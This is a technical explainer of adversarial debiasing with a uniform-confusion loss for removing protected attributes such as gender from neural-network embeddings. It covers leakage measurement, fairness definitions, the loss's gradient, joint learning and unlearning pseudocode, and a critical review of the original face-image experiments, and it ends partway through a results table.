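# Adversarial debiasing with a uniform-confusion loss: removing protected attributes from learned representations

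## What does it mean to remove a protected attribute from an embedding?

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network so that the embedding, its internal description of a person, does not reveal a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a property, such as gender, race or age, that should play no part in the task. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the embedding, while the network learns to make that prediction fail. With a uniform-confusion loss, the network learns to make the adversary give every group the same probability. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) applied this loss to photographs of faces.

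One task was to estimate age from pictures of actors on the film website IMDb. In the cleaned collection of 60,000 images, the women tend to be young and the men older, a pattern that comes from the film business and does not hold outside it. A network trained on these pictures can reduce its training error by detecting which faces are women's and lowering its age estimates for them. When applied to the general public, a network that does this underestimates the ages of older women and overestimates the ages of young men.

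### What an embedding carries

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a network computes from an input before the final classification. The layers that compute it are called the encoder. In Alvi and colleagues' age estimator, the encoder turns the pixels of a face into 4,096 numbers, and one last layer turns those into probabilities for age bands, most of them five years wide.

An embedding can encode gender across many of its 4,096 numbers, so inspecting them one by one may not reveal it. Researchers instead freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the embeddings. If the attacker beats guessing on new examples, the embeddings contain information about the attribute, and the margin over guessing is the leakage. Alvi and colleagues predicted gender with 99% accuracy from the embeddings of an ordinary age estimator, compared with 50% for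 guessing.

Attributes turn up in embeddings even when the training data give the network no reason to use them, so the skew in the celebrity pictures cannot be the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text encoders on tweets for two tasks, telling positive from negative sentiment and detecting whether a tweet mentions another user. They balanced the data so that each demographic group made up half of every class. Attackers still predicted the author's race (inferred from dialect and location) with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment encoder and 71.5% from the mention encoder, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy for gender and age was about 60%. When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the sentiment data so that race correlated with sentiment, accuracy for race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, which means most of the leakage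 was already present with balanced data.

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, isolated the effect further by training a network to recognise objects using only colour images. A simple linear classifier could then tell from the network's features whether a new image was in colour or grey with 82% accuracy, although the network had not been trained on any grey images. This is probably because features that help with one task usually vary with other things too, as skin texture and hair do with both age and gender, and ordinary training has no term to remove the extra information.

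The same is true of newer networks. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined a face-recognition network trained only to tell people apart. A nonlinear attacker predicted gender from the network's embeddings with 95.8% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, and a linear attacker with 65.1%.

### Why withholding the attribute does not help

Keeping a protected attribute out of a network's input does not necessarily keep it out of the embedding. A photograph of a face has no gender column to remove, yet the age estimator still encoded gender. A table of loan applications does have such a column, but deleting it fails because other columns act as proxies, features that correlate with the protected attribute. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to judge applications without considering gender. If the employment history lists "nurse", the applicant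 is probably a woman. The bank can't easily delete the employment history too, because it is relevant to whether the applicant will repay.

The problem predates the use of deep learning on faces. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls it redundant encoding. For example, years of online activity can reveal a person's sex or sexual orientation even after someone deletes those fields from a social-media profile. A proxy can also be a combination of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts the name on a résumé, which reveals gender by itself, with a browsing history, which reveals it only as a whole. Reviewers who check one column at a time will catch the name but may well miss the browsing history.

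*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written from the American lending company Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as neutral-looking features that can carry the protected attribute. Sharma discusses proxy capacity, which is how well the attribute can be recreated from a feature, and argues for measuring it at the feature's most revealing value instead of on average. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for a few of its members. Its overall correlation with the group is weak, but a model that splits on it can identify those few people as members with certainty.

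Deleting a proxy also removes any other information it carries. In another of Sharma's examples, length of credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age. Capping the value at some number of years would hide much of the age information and keep part of the predictive signal. Debiasing an embedding also aims to hide the protected attribute while keeping other useful information, but it acts on the whole vector at once, so it can in principle remove information carried by combinations of features that nobody has listed.

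### Removal as independence

Strictly, removing an attribute $A$ from an embedding $Z$ means making the two statistically independent, so that $Z$ has the same distribution in every group. In the age estimator, the encoder would map women's faces to a cloud of points with the same shape, position and density as the cloud for men's faces. No attacker, however powerful, could then use $Z$ to guess $A$ more accurately than someone who knows only the sizes of the groups.

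*MUtE* (2026) points out that an encoder can make its output independent of the protected attribute by mapping every input to the same constant vector, but this destroys all other information too. A usable definition must therefore also say what the embedding should keep. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) requires it to keep information about one named target, such as age. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) requires it to keep as much of the original input as possible apart from the attribute, so that a decoder given both the embedding and the attribute can rebuild the input. This broader requirement suits an embedding meant for many later uses, while an age estimator only needs information about age.

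The two demands sometimes contradict each other. A face-recognition embedding is meant to identify a person, and a person's identity determines their recorded gender. Öztürk and colleagues show that an embedding from which identity can always be recovered cannot be independent of gender, so removing gender must reduce recognition accuracy. Age does not determine gender, but where the two correlate, as among the actors, full independence can still reduce accuracy.

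Much published work hides the attribute only from linear classifiers, which is a weaker goal than independence. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that erases what linear classifiers can use, to their face embeddings. The linear attacker's score fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, about chance, but the nonlinear attacker's score barely changed, from 95.8% to 96.0%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that several methods built to resist nonlinear attackers also leave gender partly recoverable from language-model embeddings. A claim that an attribute has been removed means little unless it specifies the kind of attacker that failed to recover it.

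### Privacy, fairness and robustness

People remove protected attributes from embeddings for at least three reasons, which they often conflate because the mathematics looks similar. Zhao and colleagues treat all three as instances of one problem, but each has a different criterion for success.

Privacy concerns what the embedding itself reveals. If a thief copies a company's stored embeddings of its customers' faces, the thief should be unable to work out anybody's gender from them. The test is whether a strong attacker can predict gender from the embeddings. The age estimates do not matter for this goal.

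Fairness concerns the predictions, so we test it by comparing the estimates that men and women receive. An age estimator could keep gender in its embedding but ignore it in its last layer. A thief who stole the embeddings could then recover customers' gender, even though gender would not affect their age estimates. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, an early use of an adversary against protected attributes, Edwards and Storkey (2015) addressed both fairness and privacy. They predicted income from census records without favouring a gender, and they removed surnames printed on photographs of faces.

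Robustness means staying accurate on data that lack the training set's bias. For example, a robust age estimator works on a population where women are as old as men. The adversarial technique largely grew out of this aim. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted a network trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, to work on another, such as book reviews. The attribute to remove was the kind of data, or domain. Leakage matters in that setting only if it lowers accuracy, because nobody needs to hide whether a review is about a film or a book.

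Fairness needs a sharper definition before anyone can test it. Let a shop use the age estimator for a yes-or-no decision $\hat{Y}$, with $\hat{Y}=1$ for "over 40", and let $Y$ be the truth. Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this permits careful decisions in one group and careless ones in another, provided the percentages match. It also rules out a perfectly accurate classifier whenever the groups really differ, as they do among the actors. Their alternative, equalised odds, compares only people with the same true outcome:

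$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man}, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

For $y=1$, this requires equal true-positive rates, the shares of over-40s whom the classifier correctly labels as over 40. For $y=0$, it requires equal false-positive rates, the shares of younger people whom it wrongly labels as over 40. A perfect classifier always meets both requirements.

If an embedding is independent of gender, any classifier that uses only the embedding satisfies demographic parity, but it may not satisfy equalised odds. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are over 40, and the embedding is 1 for older men and younger women and 0 for everyone else. Half of each gender gets a 1, so the embedding is independent of gender. Yet a classifier that reads 1 as "over 40" is right about every man and wrong about every woman. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix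 that, with balanced data, an embedding without leakage does ensure equalised odds, but their proof has a gap. In that setting, demographic parity only makes the sum of the true-positive and false-positive rates equal across groups, and groups with the same sum can have very different errors. Training for accuracy makes such an extreme embedding unlikely, but milder versions are possible, and testing whether an attacker can predict gender better than chance would not detect them.

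### The measures behind the method

Given one embedding, the adversary might output a score of 2.2 for "woman" and 0 for "man".

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which here gives 0.90 for "woman" and 0.10 for "man". Cross-entropy, $-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$, measures how badly the probabilities $p$ fit a target $t$. If the face is a woman's, the loss is $-\ln 0.90 = 0.11$, and if it is a man's, the loss is $-\ln 0.10 = 2.30$. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 0.33 here, and its maximum for two groups is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, at an even split. Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k t_k \ln (t_k/p_k)$, is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target, and is zero only when $p$ and $t$ are equal. With an even split as the target, the cross-entropy is 1.20 and the divergence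 is $1.20 - 0.69 = 0.51$.

Mutual information, $I(A;Z)$, measures how much knowing the embedding $Z$ reduces the entropy of the attribute $A$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The entropy that remains equals the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier can reach when it predicts $A$ from $Z$. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, removal is complete when even the best possible classifier has an average loss of 0.69 nats. If an attacker's classifier has a loss of 0.40, at least 0.29 nats of information about $A$ remain in the embedding. Öztürk and colleagues stress that a loss of 0.69 does not prove removal, because the attacker's classifier may simply be a poor one.

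### Encoder, task classifier and adversary

Nobody can compute the best possible classifier for a large embedding, so adversarial training uses a neural network, the adversary, in its place. The encoder turns a face into an embedding, from which the task classifier predicts the age band and the adversary predicts the gender. Training commonly alternates between two steps. The first trains the adversary to predict gender while the encoder stays fixed. The second keeps the adversary fixed and trains the encoder and task classifier to predict age, while also training the encoder to change the embedding so that the adversary does worse. The adversary then learns to use whatever traces of gender remain. After training, only the encoder and the task classifier stay in use.

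In the classic form the encoder $h$ and the task classifier $c$ minimise

$$L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)), a),$$

where $x$ is the face, $y$ the age band, $a$ the gender and $L$ the cross-entropy, while the adversary minimises its own loss $L(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)), a)$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the encoder gives up on age in order to hide gender.

Ganin and colleagues found a convenient way to do this in a single pass, called gradient reversal. A network learns by computing the gradient, the direction in which changing its weights would raise the loss fastest, and taking a small step the opposite way. Gradient reversal adds a layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the embedding forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. As a result, the adversary's weights move to lower its loss, while the encoder's weights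 move to raise it.

The adversary and encoder need to be somewhat balanced. Edwards and Storkey, who alternated the steps instead, observed that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder very weak gradients, while a poor one gives it uninformative gradients. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, but this helped only sometimes. Alvi and colleagues kept the three parts and the alternation, but trained the encoder to make the adversary's output assign equal probability to every group rather than to increase the adversary's loss.

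## How does training with a uniform-confusion loss work?

The uniform-confusion loss comes from research on object recognition that involved no protected attribute. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) describes robots that learn to recognise household objects from standard image collections and then do worse in people's homes, where the images look different. An owner might label a handful of objects for the robot, but not thousands. Tzeng and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to give images from the two settings, or domains, similar embeddings, so that a classifier trained mainly on one would also work on the other.

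### The loss

In one experiment, the domains were product photographs from Amazon and webcam pictures of the same kinds of office objects. Tzeng and colleagues added a layer to the network that predicts the domain from the embedding. This layer is the adversary. If it gives domain $d$ the probability $q_d$, and there are $D$ domains, the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \log q_d .$$

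This is the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution as the target, which was 1.20 for the earlier output of 0.90 and 0.10. For a protected attribute, groups replace domains. The loss reaches its minimum, $\log D$, only when every group has probability $1/D$, so the minimum is 0.69 for two groups and 1.39 for four. The loss has no maximum, because $-\log q_d$ grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. For an output of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 2.31.

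The confusion loss depends on the adversary's output, not on the true group. A man's face and a woman's face have the same loss if the adversary gives them the same output. Only the adversary's own loss uses the true group, so only the adversary's training needs labels for the attribute.

Tzeng and colleagues gave the confusion loss a weight of 0.01 relative to the object-recognition loss. They then tested how much domain information remained by training a new classifier on embeddings of 160 pictures, half from Amazon and half from a webcam. It identified the source with 99% accuracy from the original network's embeddings, but with only 56% after confusion training. A classifier trained on so few pictures is fairly weak, so the 56% may understate how much domain information remained. Average recognition accuracy on object categories with no labelled pictures in the new domain also rose slightly,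 from 62.0% to 64.8%, with the confusion loss alone.

### Why the two losses need separate steps

The adversary's loss is lowest when it assigns all the probability to the correct group, while the confusion loss is lowest when it spreads the probability evenly across groups. Training every weight in the network to minimise the sum of the two losses produces a compromise that removes no information about the protected attribute from the representation.

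Adding a cross-entropy against the uniform distribution to a cross-entropy against the true label is equivalent to using one cross-entropy against a blend of the two targets. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) shows this for ordinary image classifiers and uses the blend deliberately, under the name label smoothing, to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. Suppose the adversary's loss has weight 1 and the confusion loss has weight 0.1. For a woman's face, the blended target is then 95.5% "woman" and 4.5% "man". The network can meet this target with an embedding that encodes gender perfectly, as long as the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of 95.5%.

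The solution is to restrict which weights each loss can change. If the confusion loss could change the adversary, training could set the adversary's weights to zero, which would make every output uniform and leave the embedding as it was. If the adversary's loss could change the encoder, training would make gender easier to read from the embedding. Tzeng and colleagues therefore use the usual alternation:

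$$\min_{\theta_{\text{adv}}} L_{\text{adv}} \ \text{ with } \theta_{\text{enc}} \text{ fixed}, \qquad \min_{\theta_{\text{enc}}} L_{\text{conf}} \ \text{ with } \theta_{\text{adv}} \text{ fixed},$$

where $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ and $\theta_{\text{enc}}$ are the weights of the adversary and the encoder, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's cross-entropy. In the second update, the gradient must still pass back through the adversary's fixed weights, because that is the only route from the confusion loss to the encoder.

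The adversary should be updated before the encoder, because the confusion loss works best once the adversary has found the information that the encoder should remove. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, followed this order in every batch when they used the same loss to remove information about the scanner from embeddings of brain scans. They also trained the adversary before any removal began, until the main task had converged. If the adversary could not identify the scanner before removal, its failure to do so afterward would not be evidence that the information had been removed.

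The embeddings also need recomputing during training, because each update to the encoder changes them. Preložnik and Špiclin (2026), in *Adaptive multi-stage domain unlearning for white-matter lesion segmentation*, run the images through the network again before computing each confusion loss.

### Joint learning and unlearning

Alvi and colleagues turned this procedure into joint learning and unlearning (JLU), an algorithm for removing several attributes at once. The network has a primary branch, the task classifier, and a secondary branch for each unwanted attribute. Each secondary branch is a separate adversary that receives the same embedding. For example, a network trained to estimate age while ignoring gender, ancestral origin and head direction needs three secondary branches.

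With $M$ unwanted attributes, the joint loss is

$$L = L_p + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m L_m + \frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} L_{\text{conf},m} .$$

Here $L_p$ is the cross-entropy on the main task, $L_m$ is the cross-entropy of the adversary for attribute $m$, and $L_{\text{conf},m}$ is the confusion loss computed from that adversary's output. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta_m$ are set by hand.

JLU never minimises this whole expression in one step. An inner loop trains the adversaries on the middle term, with the encoder frozen, until the gradient of their loss is zero. An outer step then freezes the adversaries and updates the encoder and the task classifier on $L_p + \alpha L_{\text{conf}}$, where $L_{\text{conf}}$ is the average of the separate confusion losses. The two alternate until the end of training:

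```
start with a pretrained encoder E
repeat:
    # inner loop: E and the task classifier C stay fixed
    repeat until the adversaries' loss stops falling:
        for each unwanted attribute m:
            draw images x and group labels a from dataset m
            q = softmax(adversary_m(E(x)))
            update adversary_m to reduce beta_m * cross_entropy(a, q)

    # outer step: the adversaries stay fixed
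    draw images x and task labels y from the main dataset
    loss = cross_entropy(y, softmax(C(E(x))))
    for each unwanted attribute m:
        draw images x from dataset m        # no labels needed here
        q = softmax(adversary_m(E(x)))
        loss = loss + (alpha / M) * mean over groups of (-log q)
    update E and C to reduce loss
```

Alvi and colleagues don't make clear how often the adversaries are retrained. Their listing counts the outer loop in epochs, which are full passes through the data, but their text describes finding the best adversary "at each iteration". Retraining the adversaries before every encoder update takes far more computation than retraining them once per epoch, but it keeps them much better fitted to the current embedding. The pseudocode above follows the text.

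A larger $\alpha$ makes the encoder sacrifice more task accuracy to confuse the adversaries. Because the formula averages the confusion losses, adding attributes reduces the weight on removing each one. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and three attributes, each confusion loss has a weight of 0.033.

The adversaries share no parameters, and the encoder is fixed while they learn, so the weight $\beta_m$ does not affect which adversary is best for a given embedding. In plain gradient descent, it only scales the learning rate of adversary $m$. Alvi and colleagues suggest that weighting the adversaries differently might help with attributes that are hard to remove. A separate weight on each confusion loss would be more direct, because that term changes the encoder.

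### Separate datasets for separate attributes

Each branch can learn from its own collection of images, which makes JLU practical when no collection has labels for everything. The pictures of actors had labels for age and gender. For ancestral origin, Alvi and colleagues collected 14,000 faces through an image search engine and sorted them by hand into four groups: sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian subcontinent, Europe and East Asia. For head direction, they trained on 24,000 images from an existing collection, divided into five directions from left to right profile. Methods that rebalance the training data need a label for every unwanted attribute on every image, which few collections have.

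The disadvantage is that the adversary for ancestral origin receives only the faces from the search engine. The confusion loss therefore trains the encoder to hide ancestral origin in those faces, but doesn't guarantee that the encoder will also hide it in the actors' faces. The effect should carry over if the encoder handles the two collections similarly, but checking this would require ancestral-origin labels for some of the actors' faces.

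Dinsdale and colleagues point out that when the full dataset contains a troublesome bias, researchers can also choose to restrict the adversary and the confusion loss to a matched subset, such as people of similar ages from every scanner. The main task can still use all the labelled images.

### The reported settings

Alvi and colleagues used VGG-M, an image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The convolutional layers detect patterns in local patches of the image, and the output of the second fully connected layer is the embedding. They started from a version of the network already trained on a large collection of faces and froze the convolutional layers, because updating them slowed training without significantly improving results.

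Only the encoder's two fully connected layers change during unlearning. The convolutional layers keep whatever they learned about gender from the earlier training on faces, so the fully connected layers have to filter it out. An attacker who could see the output of the convolutional layers could probably still predict gender, even if the final embedding didn't reveal it.

They set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and every $\beta_m$ to 1. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small batches of images, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The layers that output predictions, including the adversaries, had a learning rate ten times as high, which helps the adversaries keep up with changes in the embedding.

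They also weighted each example's loss by the inverse of its class's frequency, so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. This matters because the confusion loss has a uniform target. Suppose 80% of the faces are men's and the embeddings contain almost no information about gender. The adversary then does best by outputting about 0.8 for "man" on every face, which makes the confusion loss 0.92 instead of its minimum of 0.69. The encoder can lower the loss by shifting all the embeddings in the direction that the adversary associates with women, but this removes no information about gender. With inverse-frequency weights, each man's face counts 1.25 times and each woman's face 5 times, so the two groups have equal total weight and an uninformed adversary does best by outputting 0.5. Preložnik and Špiclin get the same effect by putting equal numbers of images from each domain in every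 batch.

### The gradient

The derivative of the confusion loss shows what the encoder learns from each example. Let $s_1, \dots, s_D$ be the adversary's scores before softmax, called logits. Since $q_d = e^{s_d} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, the logarithm is $\log q_d = s_d - \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Substituting this into the loss gives

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \log \sum_{k} e^{s_k} - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} s_d .$$

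The derivative of the first term with respect to $s_d$ is $q_d$, and the derivative of the second is $-1/D$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{conf}}}{\partial s_d} = q_d - \frac{1}{D} .$$

This is a case of the general rule that the gradient of a cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the output probability minus the target probability. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* also states this rule.

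When the adversary outputs 0.90 for "woman" and 0.10 for "man", the gradient of the confusion loss is $+0.40$ for the "woman" logit and $-0.40$ for the "man" logit. Training moves against the gradient, so the encoder changes the embedding to lower the score for "woman" and raise the score for "man". If the face is a woman's, the gradient of the adversary's own loss is $-0.10$ and $+0.10$, which has the opposite sign. If it is a man's, that gradient is $+0.90$ and $-0.90$, which has the same sign as the gradient of the confusion loss. With two groups, the losses conflict only on faces that the adversary classifies correctly.

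To reach the encoder, the gradient passes through the adversary's weights. For a linear adversary with logits $s = Wz + b$, where $z$ is the embedding, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{conf}}}{\partial z} = W^{\top}(q - u),$$

where $u$ is the vector whose entries are all $1/D$. The part in brackets is bounded: with two groups, no entry can exceed 0.5 in size. The weights $W$ have no such limit, so an adversary with large weights can produce large changes in the embedding. If $W$ ignores some direction in the embedding, the gradient in that direction is zero, and the confusion loss does nothing to remove information stored there.

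Alvi and colleagues report approximating the confusion loss in JLU with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the adversary's output and the uniform distribution. They do not specify the order of the two, so anyone reproducing the work has to choose one. If the uniform distribution comes first, the divergence equals $L_{\text{conf}} - \log D$ and has exactly the gradient derived above. In the reverse order, the divergence has the same minimum but a different gradient, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising the entropy of the adversary's output.

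### A worked example with two points

In this example, the embedding is a single number, $z$, with all members of group A at $z = +1$ and all members of group B at $z = -1$. The adversary assigns group A the probability $\sigma(2z)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, the two-group case of softmax. To keep the arithmetic simple, training moves the points directly instead of changing an encoder's weights.

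At $z = +1$, the adversary's output for group A is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The confusion loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln 0.88 + \ln 0.12\right) = 1.13 .$$

The gradient with respect to the logit is $0.88 - 0.50 = 0.38$. The adversary multiplies $z$ by 2, so the gradient with respect to $z$ is $2 \times 0.38 = 0.76$. A step of size 0.5 moves group A from $+1$ to $1 - 0.5 \times 0.76 = +0.62$. By symmetry, group B moves from $-1$ to $-0.62$. The adversary's output for group A is now 0.78, and the confusion loss has fallen to 0.87.

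The loss is now more than halfway to its minimum of 0.69, but the embedding contains as much information about group membership as before. All of group A is still on one side of zero and all of group B is on the other, so even the old adversary classifies everyone correctly. Retraining the adversary also restores its confidence. If its weight rises from 2 to 3.23, it outputs 0.88 for group A again and the confusion loss returns to 1.13, so the loss fell only because the adversary was outdated.

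In this example, further steps against the old adversary would move the points to $\pm 0.34$, then $\pm 0.18$, and on toward zero, where the groups coincide. This works only because the embedding is a single number and the adversary uses it.

This can fail when the embedding has a second coordinate. Suppose group A is at $(+1, +1)$ and group B is at $(-1, -1)$, and the adversary uses only the first coordinate, again with $\sigma(2z_1)$. The second coordinate receives no gradient, so it stays at $+1$ or $-1$ while the first shrinks towards zero. The confusion loss approaches its minimum and the adversary's outputs approach 0.5, but an adversary retrained on the second coordinate would separate the groups perfectly. Alvi and colleagues' embedding has 4,096 coordinates, so group information could remain in many more places. Retraining the adversary lets it find the remaining information, which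 the next encoder update can then reduce.

### How much to retrain the adversary

JLU retrains the adversary until the gradient is zero, but the example shows that this is not always possible. When the groups are perfectly separable, a larger weight always gives the adversary a lower loss, so the loss approaches zero without reaching a minimum. The inner loop then needs another stopping rule, such as a fixed number of steps, but Alvi and colleagues do not report one.

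*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced a related contest between an image generator and a classifier, alternates a fixed number of classifier steps with one generator step. Training the classifier to completion before each generator step would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset the classifier would overfit, learning quirks of the training examples.

A very confident adversary can also destabilise the encoder. In the one-number example, suppose that the adversary is retrained after every step until its output for group A is 0.88 again. When the points are at $\pm 0.62$, the adversary's weight is 3.23, the gradient is 1.23, and a step of 0.5 brings the points to $\pm 0.004$. The adversary then needs a weight of about 470 to reach 0.88. The gradient becomes about 180, and the next step moves each point to roughly 90 on the opposite side of zero, leaving them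 farther apart than they were at the start. Real training takes much smaller steps than 0.5, so it would rarely fail this dramatically, but a confident adversary still needs larger weights as the groups get closer, and these produce larger changes in the embedding.

The right amount of retraining therefore depends on the learning rates, the data and the weight of the confusion loss. When Wang and colleagues applied the uniform-confusion loss to pictures of celebrities, they had to search extensively over the relative weights of the losses and the number of epochs of adversary training. They considered only settings that lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by at least one percentage point, because in the others the network was essentially the same as one trained without an adversary.

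## What did the original experiments find?

Alvi and colleagues tested joint learning and unlearning in three experiments on face images. They removed gender information from an age estimator, removed age information from gender classifiers trained on deliberately skewed data, and removed information about three attributes at once from networks trained for four tasks. Each time, they compared a "blind" network, trained using the confusion loss, to a baseline trained only on the task.

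### Age estimates without gender

The original collection of actor pictures labelled each face as the actor whose IMDb profile it came from, but many pictures show a co-star, and some have dates earlier than the actor's birth. To clean the collection, Alvi and colleagues ran 150,000 images through Microsoft's commercial face-analysis service. They dropped an image if the service disagreed with its gender label or estimated an age more than ten years from the recorded one, which left 60,000 images. Gender classifiers reached 75% accuracy on the original images and 99% on the cleaned ones. Some of that rise probably comes from losing difficult faces, because the filter also drops correctly labelled faces that the service misjudged.

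The researchers tested the age estimators on a set with equal numbers of men and women in every age band, so an unbiased estimator should predict the same distribution of ages for both. The baseline tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. The blind network was still biased, but less so. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted age distributions for men and women was 0.027, 45% lower than the baseline's 0.049.

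Overall accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.1%. This measure is lenient because it also accepts estimates in a neighbouring age band, so most estimates could fall anywhere in a 15-year range and still count as correct. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.4% for women and from 79.4% to 78.9% for men, so the gap widened from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points even though the predicted ages for women and men became more alike.

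These differences may be too small to mean much. Alvi and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs for any of their experiments. For a rough comparison, *EnD* (2021) tested another debiasing method on faces from the same IMDb collection and reported a spread of ±0.3 to ±2.3 points over three runs. With that much variation between runs, a change of 0.8 points could easily be noise.

### What the t-SNE plots show

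To examine the embedding of the network blind only to gender, Alvi and colleagues compare its t-SNE plot with the baseline's. t-SNE draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, trying to keep neighbouring points together. Men and women form separate regions in the baseline's plot but overlap in the blind network's, which Alvi and colleagues take as a demonstration that the bias is gone. They do not report how accurately a classifier could still predict gender from the blind network's embedding.

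The first plot is good evidence that the baseline encoded gender. t-SNE does not use the gender labels, so men and women would be unlikely to separate if the embeddings contained no information about gender. But the plot doesn't show how strong the separation is. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change which plots t-SNE can produce. A dataset with well-separated clusters can therefore produce the same plot as one whose clusters barely differ.

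The second plot is much weaker evidence, because t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues give an example in which adding a single point turns two clear clusters into a shapeless blob. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) reports many cases where the method fails to show existing clusters and changing its settings does not help.

Gender can also be easy to predict without affecting distances much. Suppose that 4,095 of the embedding's 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and contain no information about gender. The last coordinate is $+1$ for every woman and $-1$ for every man. The squared distance between two faces averages about 8,190, with a standard deviation of about 180 across pairs, and a difference in gender adds only 4. Men and women would overlap almost completely in a t-SNE plot, but a classifier could use the last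 coordinate to predict gender correctly for every face.

### Gender classifiers trained on extreme bias

In the second experiment, the task was to classify gender and the attribute to remove was age. Alvi and colleagues made two skewed training sets from the cleaned pictures. EB1 had only women up to 30 and men over 40, and EB2 had only women over 40 and men up to 30. (The caption of their age histograms gives the limits as under 35 and above 45 instead.) They tested the classifiers on the balanced set.

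After training on EB1, the baseline often labelled young men as women and older women as men. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 86% for the blind network. After training on EB2, the baseline reached 62% and the blind network 82%. These gains of 16 and 20 points are far too large to be the usual variation between runs.

The cause of these results is less clear. In EB1, a person's age determines their gender, so an embedding that was independent of age on those images would also be independent of gender, and the classifier could learn nothing from it. The blind network must therefore have kept some information about age on these images, or the age adversary must have learned from other images, such as the full collection, which includes older women and younger men. Alvi and colleagues do not specify which images the adversary used. If it used the full collection, the blind network benefited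 from faces that the baseline was not trained on, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the loss.

An independent test found much smaller gains. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) re-implemented the confusion loss in *Learning Not to Learn* and rebuilt the two training sets from their own cleaned version of the IMDb pictures. The loss raised accuracy on their test set from 84.4% to 85.6% after training on EB1 and from 69.8% to 69.9% after training on EB2.

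Their test set was not balanced, though. They held out a fifth of the cleaned pictures in the relevant age ranges, and in the other four fifths, young women and older men outnumbered older women and young men by 36,004 to 16,800. A network trained on EB1 could therefore do well on the test set by relying on age. A harder test is to train on one skewed set and test on the other, where every face is an exception to the pattern in the training data. On this test, where guessing would score 50%, the loss raised accuracy from 59.9% to 63.7% after training on EB1 but lowered it from 57.8% to 57.3% after training on EB2.

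The two studies also started from different networks. Kim and colleagues used one trained to recognise objects, while Alvi and colleagues used one trained on faces, which may already have had features that distinguish men from women at any age. The gains of 16 and 20 points might depend on that starting point.

The re-implemented loss did better when the bias was a colour. Kim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats using only bright dogs and dark cats, and the loss raised test accuracy from 92.5% to 95.2%. With dark dogs and bright cats, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4%. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) cites earlier results for handwritten digits whose colours matched their values in training, where the loss raised accuracy from 47.6% to 67.6% at the strongest bias. Kim and colleagues suggest that colour is easier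 to remove because it is independent of what the network has to recognise, whereas age and gender are not completely independent of each other.

### Removing three attributes at once

The third experiment used four attributes: age, gender, ancestral origin and head direction. Each attribute in turn was the prediction task, and the encoder was trained to hide the other three. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that predict each hidden attribute from the embedding.

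| Task (accuracy, baseline to blind) | Attribute to remove | Baseline | Blind | Chance | "% unlearned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
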